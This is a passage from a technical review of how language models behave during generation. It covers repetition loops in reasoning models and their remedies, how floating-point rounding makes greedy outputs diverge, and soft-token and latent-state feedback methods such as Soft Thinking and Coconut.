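| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Looping became less common as the temperature rose. The criterion for looping is strict, and looser ones mostly added false positives, such as a long formula that a model used several times for good reason.

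The most informative comparison is between QwQ-32B and the smaller OpenThinker3 models, which were distilled from it, meaning they were trained on text it generated. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped over seven times as often, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. Harder problems also increased looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of those to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They would often find the answer and then endlessly repeat that they were about to give it.

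In one problem, the letters A to L are paired at random to form six two-letter words. The letters within each word are put in alphabetical order, then the words are too, and the task is to find the probability that the last word contains a G. OpenThinker3-1.5B began sensibly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair and made no further progress. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue it with greedy decoding. The student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's.

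### Hard steps and easy detours

Pipis and colleagues explain this example by a difference in how hard two kinds of step are to learn. The next step of a proof depends on the details of the problem, while restating a known fact is nearly always possible. Their Proposition 3.1 describes an extreme case. There are n equally common kinds of context. In context i, the training data takes the correct action aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy action a₀, the same in every context, with probability p. The learner cannot tell the contexts apart, so it has to use the same probabilities q₀, q₁, …, qₙ everywhere. Its average loss is

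−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ,

and the minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. These are just the overall frequencies of the actions, which is the best such a learner can do.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct action occurs 70 percent of the time in the data, but the learner splits that probability evenly among five candidates it can't distinguish, giving each 0.14. The easy action keeps its probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding picks it. If that action leads back to an earlier state, greedy decoding picks it again and the output loops. Three indistinguishable actions would be enough to cause this, since each would get about 0.23, which is still less than 0.3.

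Temperature changes the probability of each action without changing what the model has learned. The easy action has a probability of 0.30 at temperature 1, 0.48 at 0.5, 0.90 at 0.2 and 0.998 at 0.1. If the probabilities stay the same on every visit, the model takes the easy action about 400 times in a row on average at temperature 0.1, but less than once at temperature 1. When it leaves the loop, it still has only a one in five chance of choosing the right action.

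To test whether transformers behave like this, Pipis and colleagues trained small ones (85 million parameters) on star graphs, in which several separate paths lead from a central root to different endpoints. The model receives a scrambled list of connections, a start node next to the root and a goal at the end of one path, and has to generate a walk to the goal. The training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Every node except the root has only one way forward. The root has five, and the model must work out which one leads to the goal. The networks were large enough to represent the solution, but they did not learn it in training.

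On graphs with long paths, greedy decoding bounced back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5 percent of cases, fewer than the 20 percent expected from guessing a path. With shorter paths the model learned the choice at the root and did not loop. In a variant whose training walks sometimes tried a wrong path and came back, accuracy at temperature 1 was 72 percent, but the walks averaged 67 steps, against 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap for this reason: it gets the model out of the loop without making the right step any more probable. OpenThinker3's students also wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, after most of the looping had gone. (These star-graph figures come from the corrected version of the paper. A padding error had affected the earlier synthetic results, but not the measurements on existing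 models.)

### Errors that recur

A model can also loop when no step is hard. In another star-graph experiment, each training walk followed one of the five paths, picked at random, to its end and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05. If those errors were independent between visits to the start, greedy decoding would follow a more or less random path each time and need about five attempts to find the goal.

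The errors persisted between visits to the root. The same path ranked first on 80 percent of consecutive visits, compared with about 20 percent if the errors were independent. Greedy decoding took the top-ranked path 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal only 44 percent of the time. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99 percent, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature is therefore a good remedy when the errors are this small.

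The network's tendency to repeat its earlier choice comes at least partly from its learned probabilities, not just from copying that choice from the context. The second-ranked path, which greedy decoding does not take, also stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B similarly made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake again, several times.

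Changing the training walks removed the greedy loops. In the new walks, the first visit to a path lowered its probability by 0.1, which was split equally among the other paths. That left the visited path at 0.1 and each of the others at 0.225, so an error of 0.05 either way could not make it the most likely path again. Accuracy under greedy decoding rose to 100 percent.

### Why loops are hard to leave

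In the ordinary star-graph experiments, the probability of jumping back to the start did not rise as a loop went on. It rose toward 1 when Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand a walk that only looped. Bayes' rule explains why. If looping walks, which always jump back from the root, have a prior probability of 0.001, and ordinary walks jump back with probability 0.3, then the chance that a walk is a looping one is 0.58 after six jumps in a row and 0.994 after ten. Like the ideal predictor discussed earlier, a model that sampled with the exact probabilities would end up in a looping walk only about as often as the training data does, but greedy decoding by a model that ranks the jump first ends up in one every time.

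*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) examined the internal states of two reasoning models during loops. When a loop began, the uncertainty of the next token dropped toward zero. As the loop continued, the hidden states of a given token became almost identical from one cycle to the next, as one would expect near an attractor. Before the wording repeated, the model had often been repeating the same ideas in different words, with many sentences that began with "But" or "Wait".

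Whether a loop can end depends on the sampling method as well as the model. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that the chance of repeating a passage once more is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a repeated sentence has 15 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, that chance is 0.86, and unrestricted sampling leaves the loop after about six more copies. At 0.9999 per token, it takes about 670 more. Top-p sampling at p = 0.9 never leaves either loop while those probabilities hold, because each repeated token has a probability above 0.9 and the sampler discards all the others. Top-p sampling therefore makes a loop less likely to start than greedy decoding does, but it can also make a loop permanent. In tests on eleven models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, 71 to 100 percent of the repeated passages could no longer end under top-p sampling by the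 last ten repetitions, while all of them could still end under unrestricted sampling.

### Temperature, penalties and retraining

Raising the temperature reduces looping in independent tests. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), Qwen3-8B looped on 14.5 percent of the 200 stories it reviewed under greedy decoding and 4.5 percent at temperature 1. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops.

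The usual repetition penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared, so it also suppresses words that a text needs more than once. In Farid's experiments, a penalty of 1.2 removed the loops but made 73 percent of the outputs incoherent by his threshold. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) gives an example in which a penalty of 1.3 turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". Zhu and colleagues count only the last 100 tokens, which spares words used long before but also limits how strong a count-based penalty can become.

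DRY, a sampler popular with people who run models on their own computers, penalizes a token only if it would extend a passage copied from earlier text. By default it subtracts 0.8 × 1.75^(m−2) from the logit, where m is the length of the copied passage so far (at least two tokens), so a long copy soon becomes very unlikely. But DRY restarts the count after every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting, so m stays small in a list of short records. If the longest stretch without such a mark has six tokens, the penalty never exceeds 4.29. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, that is too small to break a loop whose tokens all have probabilities above 0.9985. Chen and Wang added a term that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 generations of structured text, this reduced the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0. They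 also found that DRY's original penalty lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, while their term on its own did not lower it.

A penalty that reduces repetition doesn't necessarily improve the text. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested the DRY penalty on texts of 16,000 tokens from eight models, including one with 120 billion parameters. At temperature 1, DRY reduced the share of texts that looped from 95–100 percent to 27–38 percent and made the text more varied, but judged quality hardly changed.

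Training can change the probabilities themselves. Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificially repeated sentences to make each copy less probable than the last, and found less repetition and better text overall. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a narrower method, which finds the token that starts the first repeat and trains the model to prefer alternatives at that position. The share of looping responses fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent for an early version of a Liquid AI model and from 22.9 to 1 percent for Qwen3.5-4B. After this training, both models scored best with nearly greedy decoding, which suggests that much of the benefit of higher temperatures had come from avoiding loops, as the stopgap view implies. These figures are the developer's own. Training for too long often created new loops.

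Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, trained text-recognition models to prefer good transcriptions over looping ones and reduced looping by up to 88 percent. This matters in practice because a looping request can nearly double the computing time for a whole group of requests. Reinforcement learning does not always reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which adds some reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning, looped just as often as the original.

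### Newer models, and what is to blame

Duan and colleagues tested a wider range of models on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They found no clear link between looping and either model size or distillation. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan and colleagues counted loops of digits as well as loops of statements. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, loops of statements fell from 10 to 4 percent of responses, while loops of digits rose from 19 to 26 percent. Loops of statements also became rarer with size among the distilled Qwen models. The learning-error account therefore still fits loops of statements, the kind that Pipis and colleagues describe. It may not explain loops of digits, which were about as common in models without reasoning training and persisted at temperature 1.

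Commercial models looped less often. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3 percent of the LoopBench tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7 percent, and neither looped on the 2025 AIME problems. The loops nearly always involved digits. Both models date from 2025 and have successors, so these rates are only a rough guide to current flagship models. The rates were also measured at the providers' default settings, and greedy decoding might produce higher ones.

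Repetition loops require feedback, but feedback alone doesn't explain why some models loop much more than others. QwQ-32B and its student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, append tokens to the context in the same way, but when Pipis and colleagues had both continue the same unfinished solution to a divisibility problem, QwQ-32B moved on while OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck. The existing context also matters. When they cut the solution off later, after the student had repeated itself for a long time, QwQ-32B also fell into the loop in all five greedy attempts.

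Repetition can also occur without learning errors. If the star-graph walks had jumped back to the start with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, a model that had learned them perfectly would never get away from the start under greedy decoding, but would eventually reach the goal at temperature 1. The repetition would come from always choosing the most likely step, because a series of such steps is not necessarily a likely walk.

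## How small differences grow during generation

In a repetition loop, small disturbances usually die out and the text returns to the same passage. Outside such loops, they can grow. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt, both with greedy decoding, may match for hundreds of tokens, then differ in a single word and have little in common afterwards. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the difference has to come from the arithmetic.

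### From a rounding error to a different text

Computers store the numbers in a network with limited precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one, so its numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. This rounding means that the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the two small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half a step and is rounded away. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together.

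*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, also shows how such errors affect a near tie. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. The gap between the two logits had shrunk from about 0.125 to almost zero. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would explain the whole change.

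Until the two runs choose different tokens, their inputs are identical. After that, one run continues a text containing "know" and the other a text containing "have", and every later prediction depends on that word. However small the error that caused the split, the inputs now differ by a whole token.

Such flips are common. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision. Across six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and three benchmarks, the two formats produced different texts for 49 to 100 percent of prompts. Recomputing only the final logits in 32-bit precision whenever the top two were close raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from the earlier layers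 dominated.

### Growth inside the network

A rounding error passes through a stack of layers before it reaches the logits, and the difference it makes can grow or shrink smoothly along the way. Farid measured this in two small models from the Pythia family, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. He computed the most that each layer could stretch a tiny change in the residual stream. Training increased this maximum in every layer, but consecutive layers stretched different directions. In the fully trained six-layer model, the whole stack stretched the worst direction roughly a thousandfold, and part of that came from the residual stream vectors themselves getting longer. If the directions had lined up, the factor would have been over a hundred million.

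Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed a random change to one token through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The difference grew quickly in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last few. In the middle layers, it was almost exactly proportional to the original change, except when that change was so small that rounding hid its effect. Attention and the feed-forward networks could both amplify differences, while normalization, which rescales the vector before each of them, counteracted this. The layer measurements were much the same in a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct.

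Other results on layers are harder to interpret. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-14B the sentence "Cats are animals" and changed one number in the hidden state at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39, by either 0.01 or 1 percent. They divided the resulting change in each number of the next layer by the original change, and called the logarithm of this ratio the quasi-Lyapunov exponent. They count positive values as divergence and negative values as convergence. In their heat maps, early layers mostly converge and deep layers mostly diverge.

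Judging each number separately can be misleading, because a change to one number spreads to all 5,120. If each then changes by 2 percent of the original change, all 5,120 count as convergent, even though the difference as a whole is 1.4 times as long as the original. One sentence and two disturbed positions are also a narrow basis for calling language models chaotic.

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) shifted the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in steps far smaller than 32-bit numbers can resolve. Most steps left the final hidden state unchanged, but a few made it jump. The median ratio of output change to input change was therefore zero, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. The means are this large because the steps are so small. For example, a jump of 0.0001 divided by a step of 10⁻¹⁰ is a million. The gap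 between the top two logits stayed above 0.5 on average, which is far too wide for such jumps to close.

One experiment induced token flips by shifting the embedding of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two logits were nearly equal. On a grid with steps of 10⁻¹⁰ around that point, the top token differed between neighboring points 15 to 16 percent of the time. Rounding error determines which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied, but otherwise it usually has no effect on the text.

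### Why generated text has no simple Lyapunov exponent

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast very small differences grow exponentially, but two generated texts either match or differ by at least one token. For any fixed number of tokens, a small enough disturbance leaves the text unchanged unless there is an exact tie between tokens. If the disturbance stays the same size and the text gets longer, a token may eventually change. The distance between the texts then soon becomes as large as the distance between two different answers and stops growing. Neither case has a period of steady exponential growth to measure.

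The growing context also complicates the usual definition, in which someone disturbs the starting state once and then leaves the system alone. A disturbed prompt stays in the context, and the model can use it again when generating each later token, so its effect need not fade. If one run adds a single word, comparing the runs position by position gives a large distance even when the remaining sentences are the same.

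Jaca and colleagues added a random vector of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the embedded prompt, about as small as 16-bit arithmetic allowed, and let the 1.5-billion-parameter model answer with greedy decoding. They compared the last-layer hidden states of the disturbed runs using the angle between them and several other distances, including one that allows for shifts in position. They also compared the sentences using a separate model that represents meaning as a vector.

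In about 90 percent of the pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink, which gives a negative exponent. Then a token differed, the distance jumped, and the exponent for that stretch became positive. An exponential curve generally fitted the change in distance poorly. The researchers give no overall exponent and say that a robust estimate isn't possible because tokens are discrete. Instead they use the first-divergence time, the number of tokens before the two runs first choose differently.

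As their main control, the researchers limited how many tokens back attention could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With a very short window they diverged almost at once, and with a long one they diverged after a delay. With intermediate windows the runs stayed together permanently, because the disturbed prompt left the window before any token differed between the runs, so only identical text remained. These results support the view that attention carries the disturbance forward and that identical tokens can erase it. The researchers still describe the model as operating near the edge of chaos, partly because its hidden states show fractal-like structure, which they treat as an indicator rather than a precise measurement.

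The time until two runs first diverge can show whether a small disturbance occasionally flips a token directly or grows exponentially until it does. Suppose a disturbance shifts the gap between the top two logits by about η, and let ρ be the density of gaps close to zero. Each token then flips with a probability of roughly ρη, so the first flip takes about 1/(ρη) tokens on average. A disturbance a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times longer to cause a flip. If the disturbance instead grows exponentially at rate λ, the same reduction delays divergence by only ln(1000)/λ steps, or about 69 steps for λ = 0.1.

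Experiments by Yuan and colleagues allow a rough test. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, all with greedy decoding. On the 2024 AIME problems in BF16, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's response to the same problem varied across the 12 set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, averaged over the problems. In FP32, the 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero for all four models.

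A relative error in FP32 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. At a steady growth rate of just 0.01 per token, it would reach size one in about 1,700 tokens, well within responses that could run to 32,768. Steady growth therefore looks unlikely, and the result is better explained by small errors that change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's average standard deviation in length was 139 tokens in FP32 and 2,774 in BF16. However, FP32 errors should be about 65,000 times smaller than BF16 errors, so near ties alone would predict even less divergence in FP32. The errors may be amplified somewhat, or they may be larger in practice than the format suggests.

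### Which exponent is missing

Farid writes that the exponent for generation "has not been measured for language models", although his own table of the field lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. The two statements are compatible, because showing that texts diverge is not the same as measuring an exponential rate per generated token. Li and colleagues define such a rate for generated text but report no value for it. The other measurements concern different systems:

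| Study | System | Disturbance | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | The layers of two Pythia models | Tiny change in the worst direction | About 1.1 to 1.2 per layer in the smaller model, 0.58 in the larger |
| Li and colleagues | The layers of Qwen2-14B | One number in the hidden state | Heat maps of exponents for a single layer |
| Jones | Soft-token loop | Tiny change in the returned vector | Positive exponents, for example 0.091 per step on one chaotic orbit |
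| Jaca and colleagues | Ordinary greedy generation | Small change in the embedded prompt | Sudden divergence, but no robust overall exponent |

The missing number is therefore the growth rate per token in the ordinary token loop. Farid lists it as an open problem and suggests that it would turn the worry about models continuing their own mistakes into something measurable. That seems optimistic, because a single exponent would not show how long the texts agree or whether the second text contains a mistake.

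### How high temperature destroys coherence

At a positive temperature, runs with different random draws soon produce different texts even if the arithmetic is exact, so their divergence is little evidence of how sensitive generation is to small differences. At high temperature, the concern is that each individual text stops making sense, which the random draws can cause without any chaotic amplification.

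Suppose that one sensible token has a logit 15 higher than each of 50,000 unsuitable ones. At temperature T, the probability of drawing an unsuitable token is

50,000·exp(−15/T) / (1 + 50,000·exp(−15/T)).

| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token at each step | Chance of 100 tokens without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 16% | About 1 in 26 million |

The formula changes smoothly between 0.8 and 1.2, yet the share of clean passages falls from nearly all to almost none. Real generation also has feedback, because a strange token enters the context and can make later predictions less certain.

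Farid measured the lowest and highest usable temperatures for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, using 200-token continuations of 40 prompts. He counted a text as repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95 percent of human passages, and as incoherent if it was less predictable to a separate model than 90 percent of them. Texts that were neither were most common at a temperature of 0.8, where they made up 82 percent of GPT-2's output and 71 percent of Pythia's. At 0.6 and 0.9 their share was below 25 percent. The usable range was wider in larger models. These criteria measure repetition and predictability, not meaning, and they would classify a tenth of the human passages as incoherent.

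Several studies describe this change as a phase transition, like the melting of ice. Farid reports that Nakaishi and colleagues (2024) found a repetitive phase in GPT-2 at low temperature and an incoherent one at high temperature. At the transition, the correlation between two parts of a text fell as a power of the distance between them, much as in natural language. This is typical of a critical point. Away from one, correlations usually fall exponentially, so distant parts soon become unrelated. Arnold and colleagues (2024) proposed statistical methods for detecting such transitions from a model's output distributions.

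A phase transition is strictly sharp only in an infinitely large system, and the example above shows that a steep but smooth change can look similar in finite texts. Farid says only that temperature produces something close to a phase transition, and notes that the upper edge of the coherent range still has no definition in dynamical terms.

He also tested accuracy on 18 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model limited to 1,024 tokens per answer, answered correctly in 28 percent of its attempts at a temperature of 0.2, 61 percent at 0.6 (the developer's recommended value), and 22 percent at both 1.0 and 1.3. Only the general pattern is informative, because the test used one small model and so few problems. But a fall in accuracy is a kind of harm that measuring the distance between texts cannot detect.

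### When divergence does harm

Two different continuations can both be correct. For example, two reviews of spacecraft propulsion, one of the topics that Jaca and colleagues used, may cover the same engines in a different order. Jaca and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and prompts like these have no single correct answer to check against. Small differences can also grow inside a loop without changing its most probable tokens. On the chaotic orbit in the table, Jones found that the most probable tokens kept repeating the same cycle of seven.

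Yuan and colleagues did measure accuracy. These are the standard deviations, in percentage points, across their 12 set-ups:

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

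A spread of 9 points is a serious problem for anyone comparing two models by a single run. Some set-ups scored above the average and others below, so the spread does not mean that rounding errors lowered the model's score by 9 points. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, and a model that solved each with an independent probability of one half would show a standard deviation of 9.1 points from chance alone. On 500 problems, with a success probability of 0.9, the standard deviation would be 1.3 points. The measured spreads for the first model are about this size or smaller, so changing the GPU may have affected its score no more than another attempt would have.

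In their accuracy test, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5 percent of the activations in each layer to zero, and accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by over 20 percent. This removes information at every layer of every pass, so the test shows the effect of sustained damage rather than of a tiny difference that the model amplifies. Such damage could cause the same failure in a system with no chaos.

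To show that divergence does harm, a study has to run the same tasks with and without the disturbance and compare average accuracy. It should count both the answers that become wrong and those that become right. Suppose that out of 1,000 problems, 60 go from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by only half a percentage point, although 11.5 percent of the results have changed and nearly every text might differ. Chance alone would produce a difference of about one point in either direction. If results changed at that rate, a study would need about 4,600 problems for a one-point loss to equal two standard errors. With 30 problems, even a 10-point loss could be due to chance.

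When an answer has no checkable result, human judges could rate the disturbed and undisturbed texts without knowing which is which. For agents, a study should also count irreversible errors separately, because an average can hide them. Islam and colleagues suspect that rounding causes a significant share of the failures in systems where several agents work together. Researchers could test this by rerunning the failed tasks at both the original precision and a higher one, then comparing how many succeed.

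## Feeding the output distribution back instead of a chosen token

A soft-token loop feeds the next-token probabilities back into the model, blended into one vector. Small errors that choosing a single token would filter out can therefore carry over to the next step. Designers want the extra detail because a blend of several tokens might let a model pursue several lines of reasoning at once.

### Soft Thinking

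Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed the best-known method of this kind. At each step of its reasoning, the model computes next-token probabilities as usual. The program keeps the likeliest tokens (10 or 15 worked best, depending on the model), rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and appends

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

to the context, where eₖ is the embedding of token k and pₖ its probability. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable token, the program goes back to choosing single tokens and the model writes its answer. The weights stay the same, so the method needs no training.

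It does rely on an approximation. The exact probability of an answer y to a question x is an average over every possible next token t,

p(y|x) = Σₜ p(t|x) p(y|x, t),

with a similar average at every later step. Soft Thinking instead runs the model once on the average embedding. The two agree if the model responds linearly to its input embedding, but in general they differ. For example, the squares of 1 and −1 average 1, while the square of their average is 0.

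Zhang and colleagues report these average accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Mathematics and science: sampled / greedy / soft | Programming: sampled / greedy / soft |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 / 84.7 / 86.3 | 85.7 / 83.2 / 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3 / 77.7 / 83.0 | 83.2 / 72.7 / 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3 / 81.9 / 82.4 | 83.1 / 77.3 / 83.8 |

Correct solutions to the mathematics and science problems were also 12 to 22 percent shorter than with ordinary sampling. The accuracy gains over sampling are small, between 0.5 and 2.5 points, and the researchers reported the best of several settings for their own method, which tends to inflate such gains. The largest improvement for QwQ-32B, from 76.9 to 83.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, is about two problems out of 30.

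Some of Soft Thinking's improvement may also come from its stopping rule, Cold Stop, rather than from the soft tokens. Without the rule, the loop often repeated itself until it hit the length limit, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to inputs unlike anything in training. Cold Stop ends the reasoning once the entropy of the next-token distribution has stayed low for a set number of steps. Without it, QwQ-32B scored 73.3 percent on the AIME and 57.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 76.9 and 62.0 percent for ordinary sampling. With it, the scores rose to 83.3 and 62.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not try the rule on ordinary or greedy generation. Pipis and colleagues found that greedy decoding also loops often, so some of Soft Thinking's large lead over greedy decoding may come from Cold Stop.

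### Returning a hidden state

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that feeds the vector at the last position after the final layer back as the next input embedding, without converting it to probabilities. This vector has already passed through the model's final normalization, which keeps its length moderate.

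The model has to learn to use such inputs. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two returned states, later the first two steps, and so on, and at each stage trained the model to predict the text that remained. The training signal passes back through the whole chain of returned states, so the model learns from states it produced itself, which teacher forcing does not allow for tokens. The results, in percent correct, cover school mathematics (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles:

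| Training and reasoning | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the gradual stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Gradual stages, with a fixed "pause" token in place of each returned state | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

The last row is the most informative, because a fixed pause token carries no information from one step to the next. On ProsQA, where the model must find a path through linked statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus", pause tokens did almost as well as returned states, so the improvement over written reasoning came mainly from the gradual training. On GSM8K, returned states scored ten points higher than pause tokens, but Coconut still fell well short of written reasoning, though it used a third as many tokens. No run in the table returned more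 than six states, which is too few to reveal a slow instability.

Without training, the same feedback fails. When Zhang and colleagues fed QwQ-32B's hidden states back to it, the model solved no AIME or LiveCodeBench problems and always ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. They think this happens because larger models usually have separate matrices for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the end, so a final hidden state does not resemble the inputs the model was trained on. An average of embeddings is closer to those inputs, but feeding back the unweighted average for the five most likely tokens still scored below 8 percent on both benchmarks. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) notes that a model cannot make equal use of every point in the region that the embeddings enclose.

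Other methods train the returned states differently. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares Coconut with CODI, in which a student model learns to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. SoftCoT, a baseline in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), leaves the main model unchanged and gives it vectors from a smaller assistant model, translated by a trained layer.

Hao and colleagues also tested whether a returned state can hold several options. In one ProsQA puzzle, they made the model continue in words after one returned state, and its most probable branch had a probability of only 0.33. After two returned states, a node on a different branch had a probability of 0.87, so the model had not settled on a branch at the first step. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) later found such signs only in models trained from scratch to reason this way. In untrained and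 fine-tuned models, the mixture of options collapsed or went unused.

### The soft-token map and its derivative

Jones's map isolates the feedback in Soft Thinking. A fixed prompt, which tells the model that it is talking with another AI and ends with "Hello!", precedes a single vector x. The next value of x is

F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T),

where z(x) holds the logits, T is the temperature and E is the matrix of token embeddings, with one row per token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, E has 151,936 rows of 896 numbers. Unlike Soft Thinking, the map averages over the whole vocabulary, which keeps it smooth.

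The states stay in the bounded region that the embeddings enclose. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from such a region into itself has a fixed point, but other states need not converge to it.

Whether small differences grow depends on the derivative of F. If p is the vector of probabilities, the softmax contributes (diag p − ppᵀ)/T, where diag p is the matrix with p on its diagonal. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses the same matrix E to compute its logits from the final hidden state h(x), so z = Eh, and the chain rule gives

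DF = (1/T) · Eᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)E · J = (1/T) · Σₚ · J.

J is the Jacobian of the network from x to h. Σₚ is the covariance of the token embeddings when tokens occur with probabilities p. It is large when the probability is spread over several tokens with dissimilar embeddings, because a slight shift in probability then moves the average embedding a long way. It approaches zero when one token has nearly all the probability. For models with separate input and output matrices, the covariance between the two sets of vectors replaces Σₚ.

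An invented example with two tokens shows the effect of each factor. Let the embeddings be the numbers 1 and −1, and let the network multiply its input by 2, so h = 2x. The logits are then 2x and −2x, and the map is F(x) = tanh(2x/T). If the first token has probability p, the variance of the embeddings is 4p(1 − p), and a small difference grows in one step by the factor (2/T) · 4p(1 − p):

| Gap between the two logits | Growth factor at T = 1 | Growth factor at T = 0.1 |
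|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.995 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 0.053 | About 10⁻²⁰ |

Lowering the temperature makes the loop ten times more sensitive at an exact tie between tokens, but almost completely insensitive once one token leads by a logit or more. A loop at low temperature is therefore very stable except near ties.

Suppose x starts at 0.01, which means probabilities of 50.5 and 49.5 percent. At T = 1, x roughly doubles at first, to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and after eight steps it reaches 0.92, which gives the first token a probability of 96 percent. If x starts at −0.01, the second token gets the 96 percent instead. After that, the loop is stable, because x settles at 0.96 or −0.96 and small differences around those values shrink more than sixfold per step. At T = 4, the growth factor is never more than a half, so starts of 70/30 and 30/70 both come within 0.02 percentage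 points of an even split after ten steps, and almost nothing remains of the initial lead.

### How mixtures collapse

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, derived the same kind of equation to explain why pretrained models fail to keep several options open. Let w be the weight on token A, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u is 1 for pure A and −1 for pure B. Then

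u(t+1) = tanh((b + L·u(t))/2).

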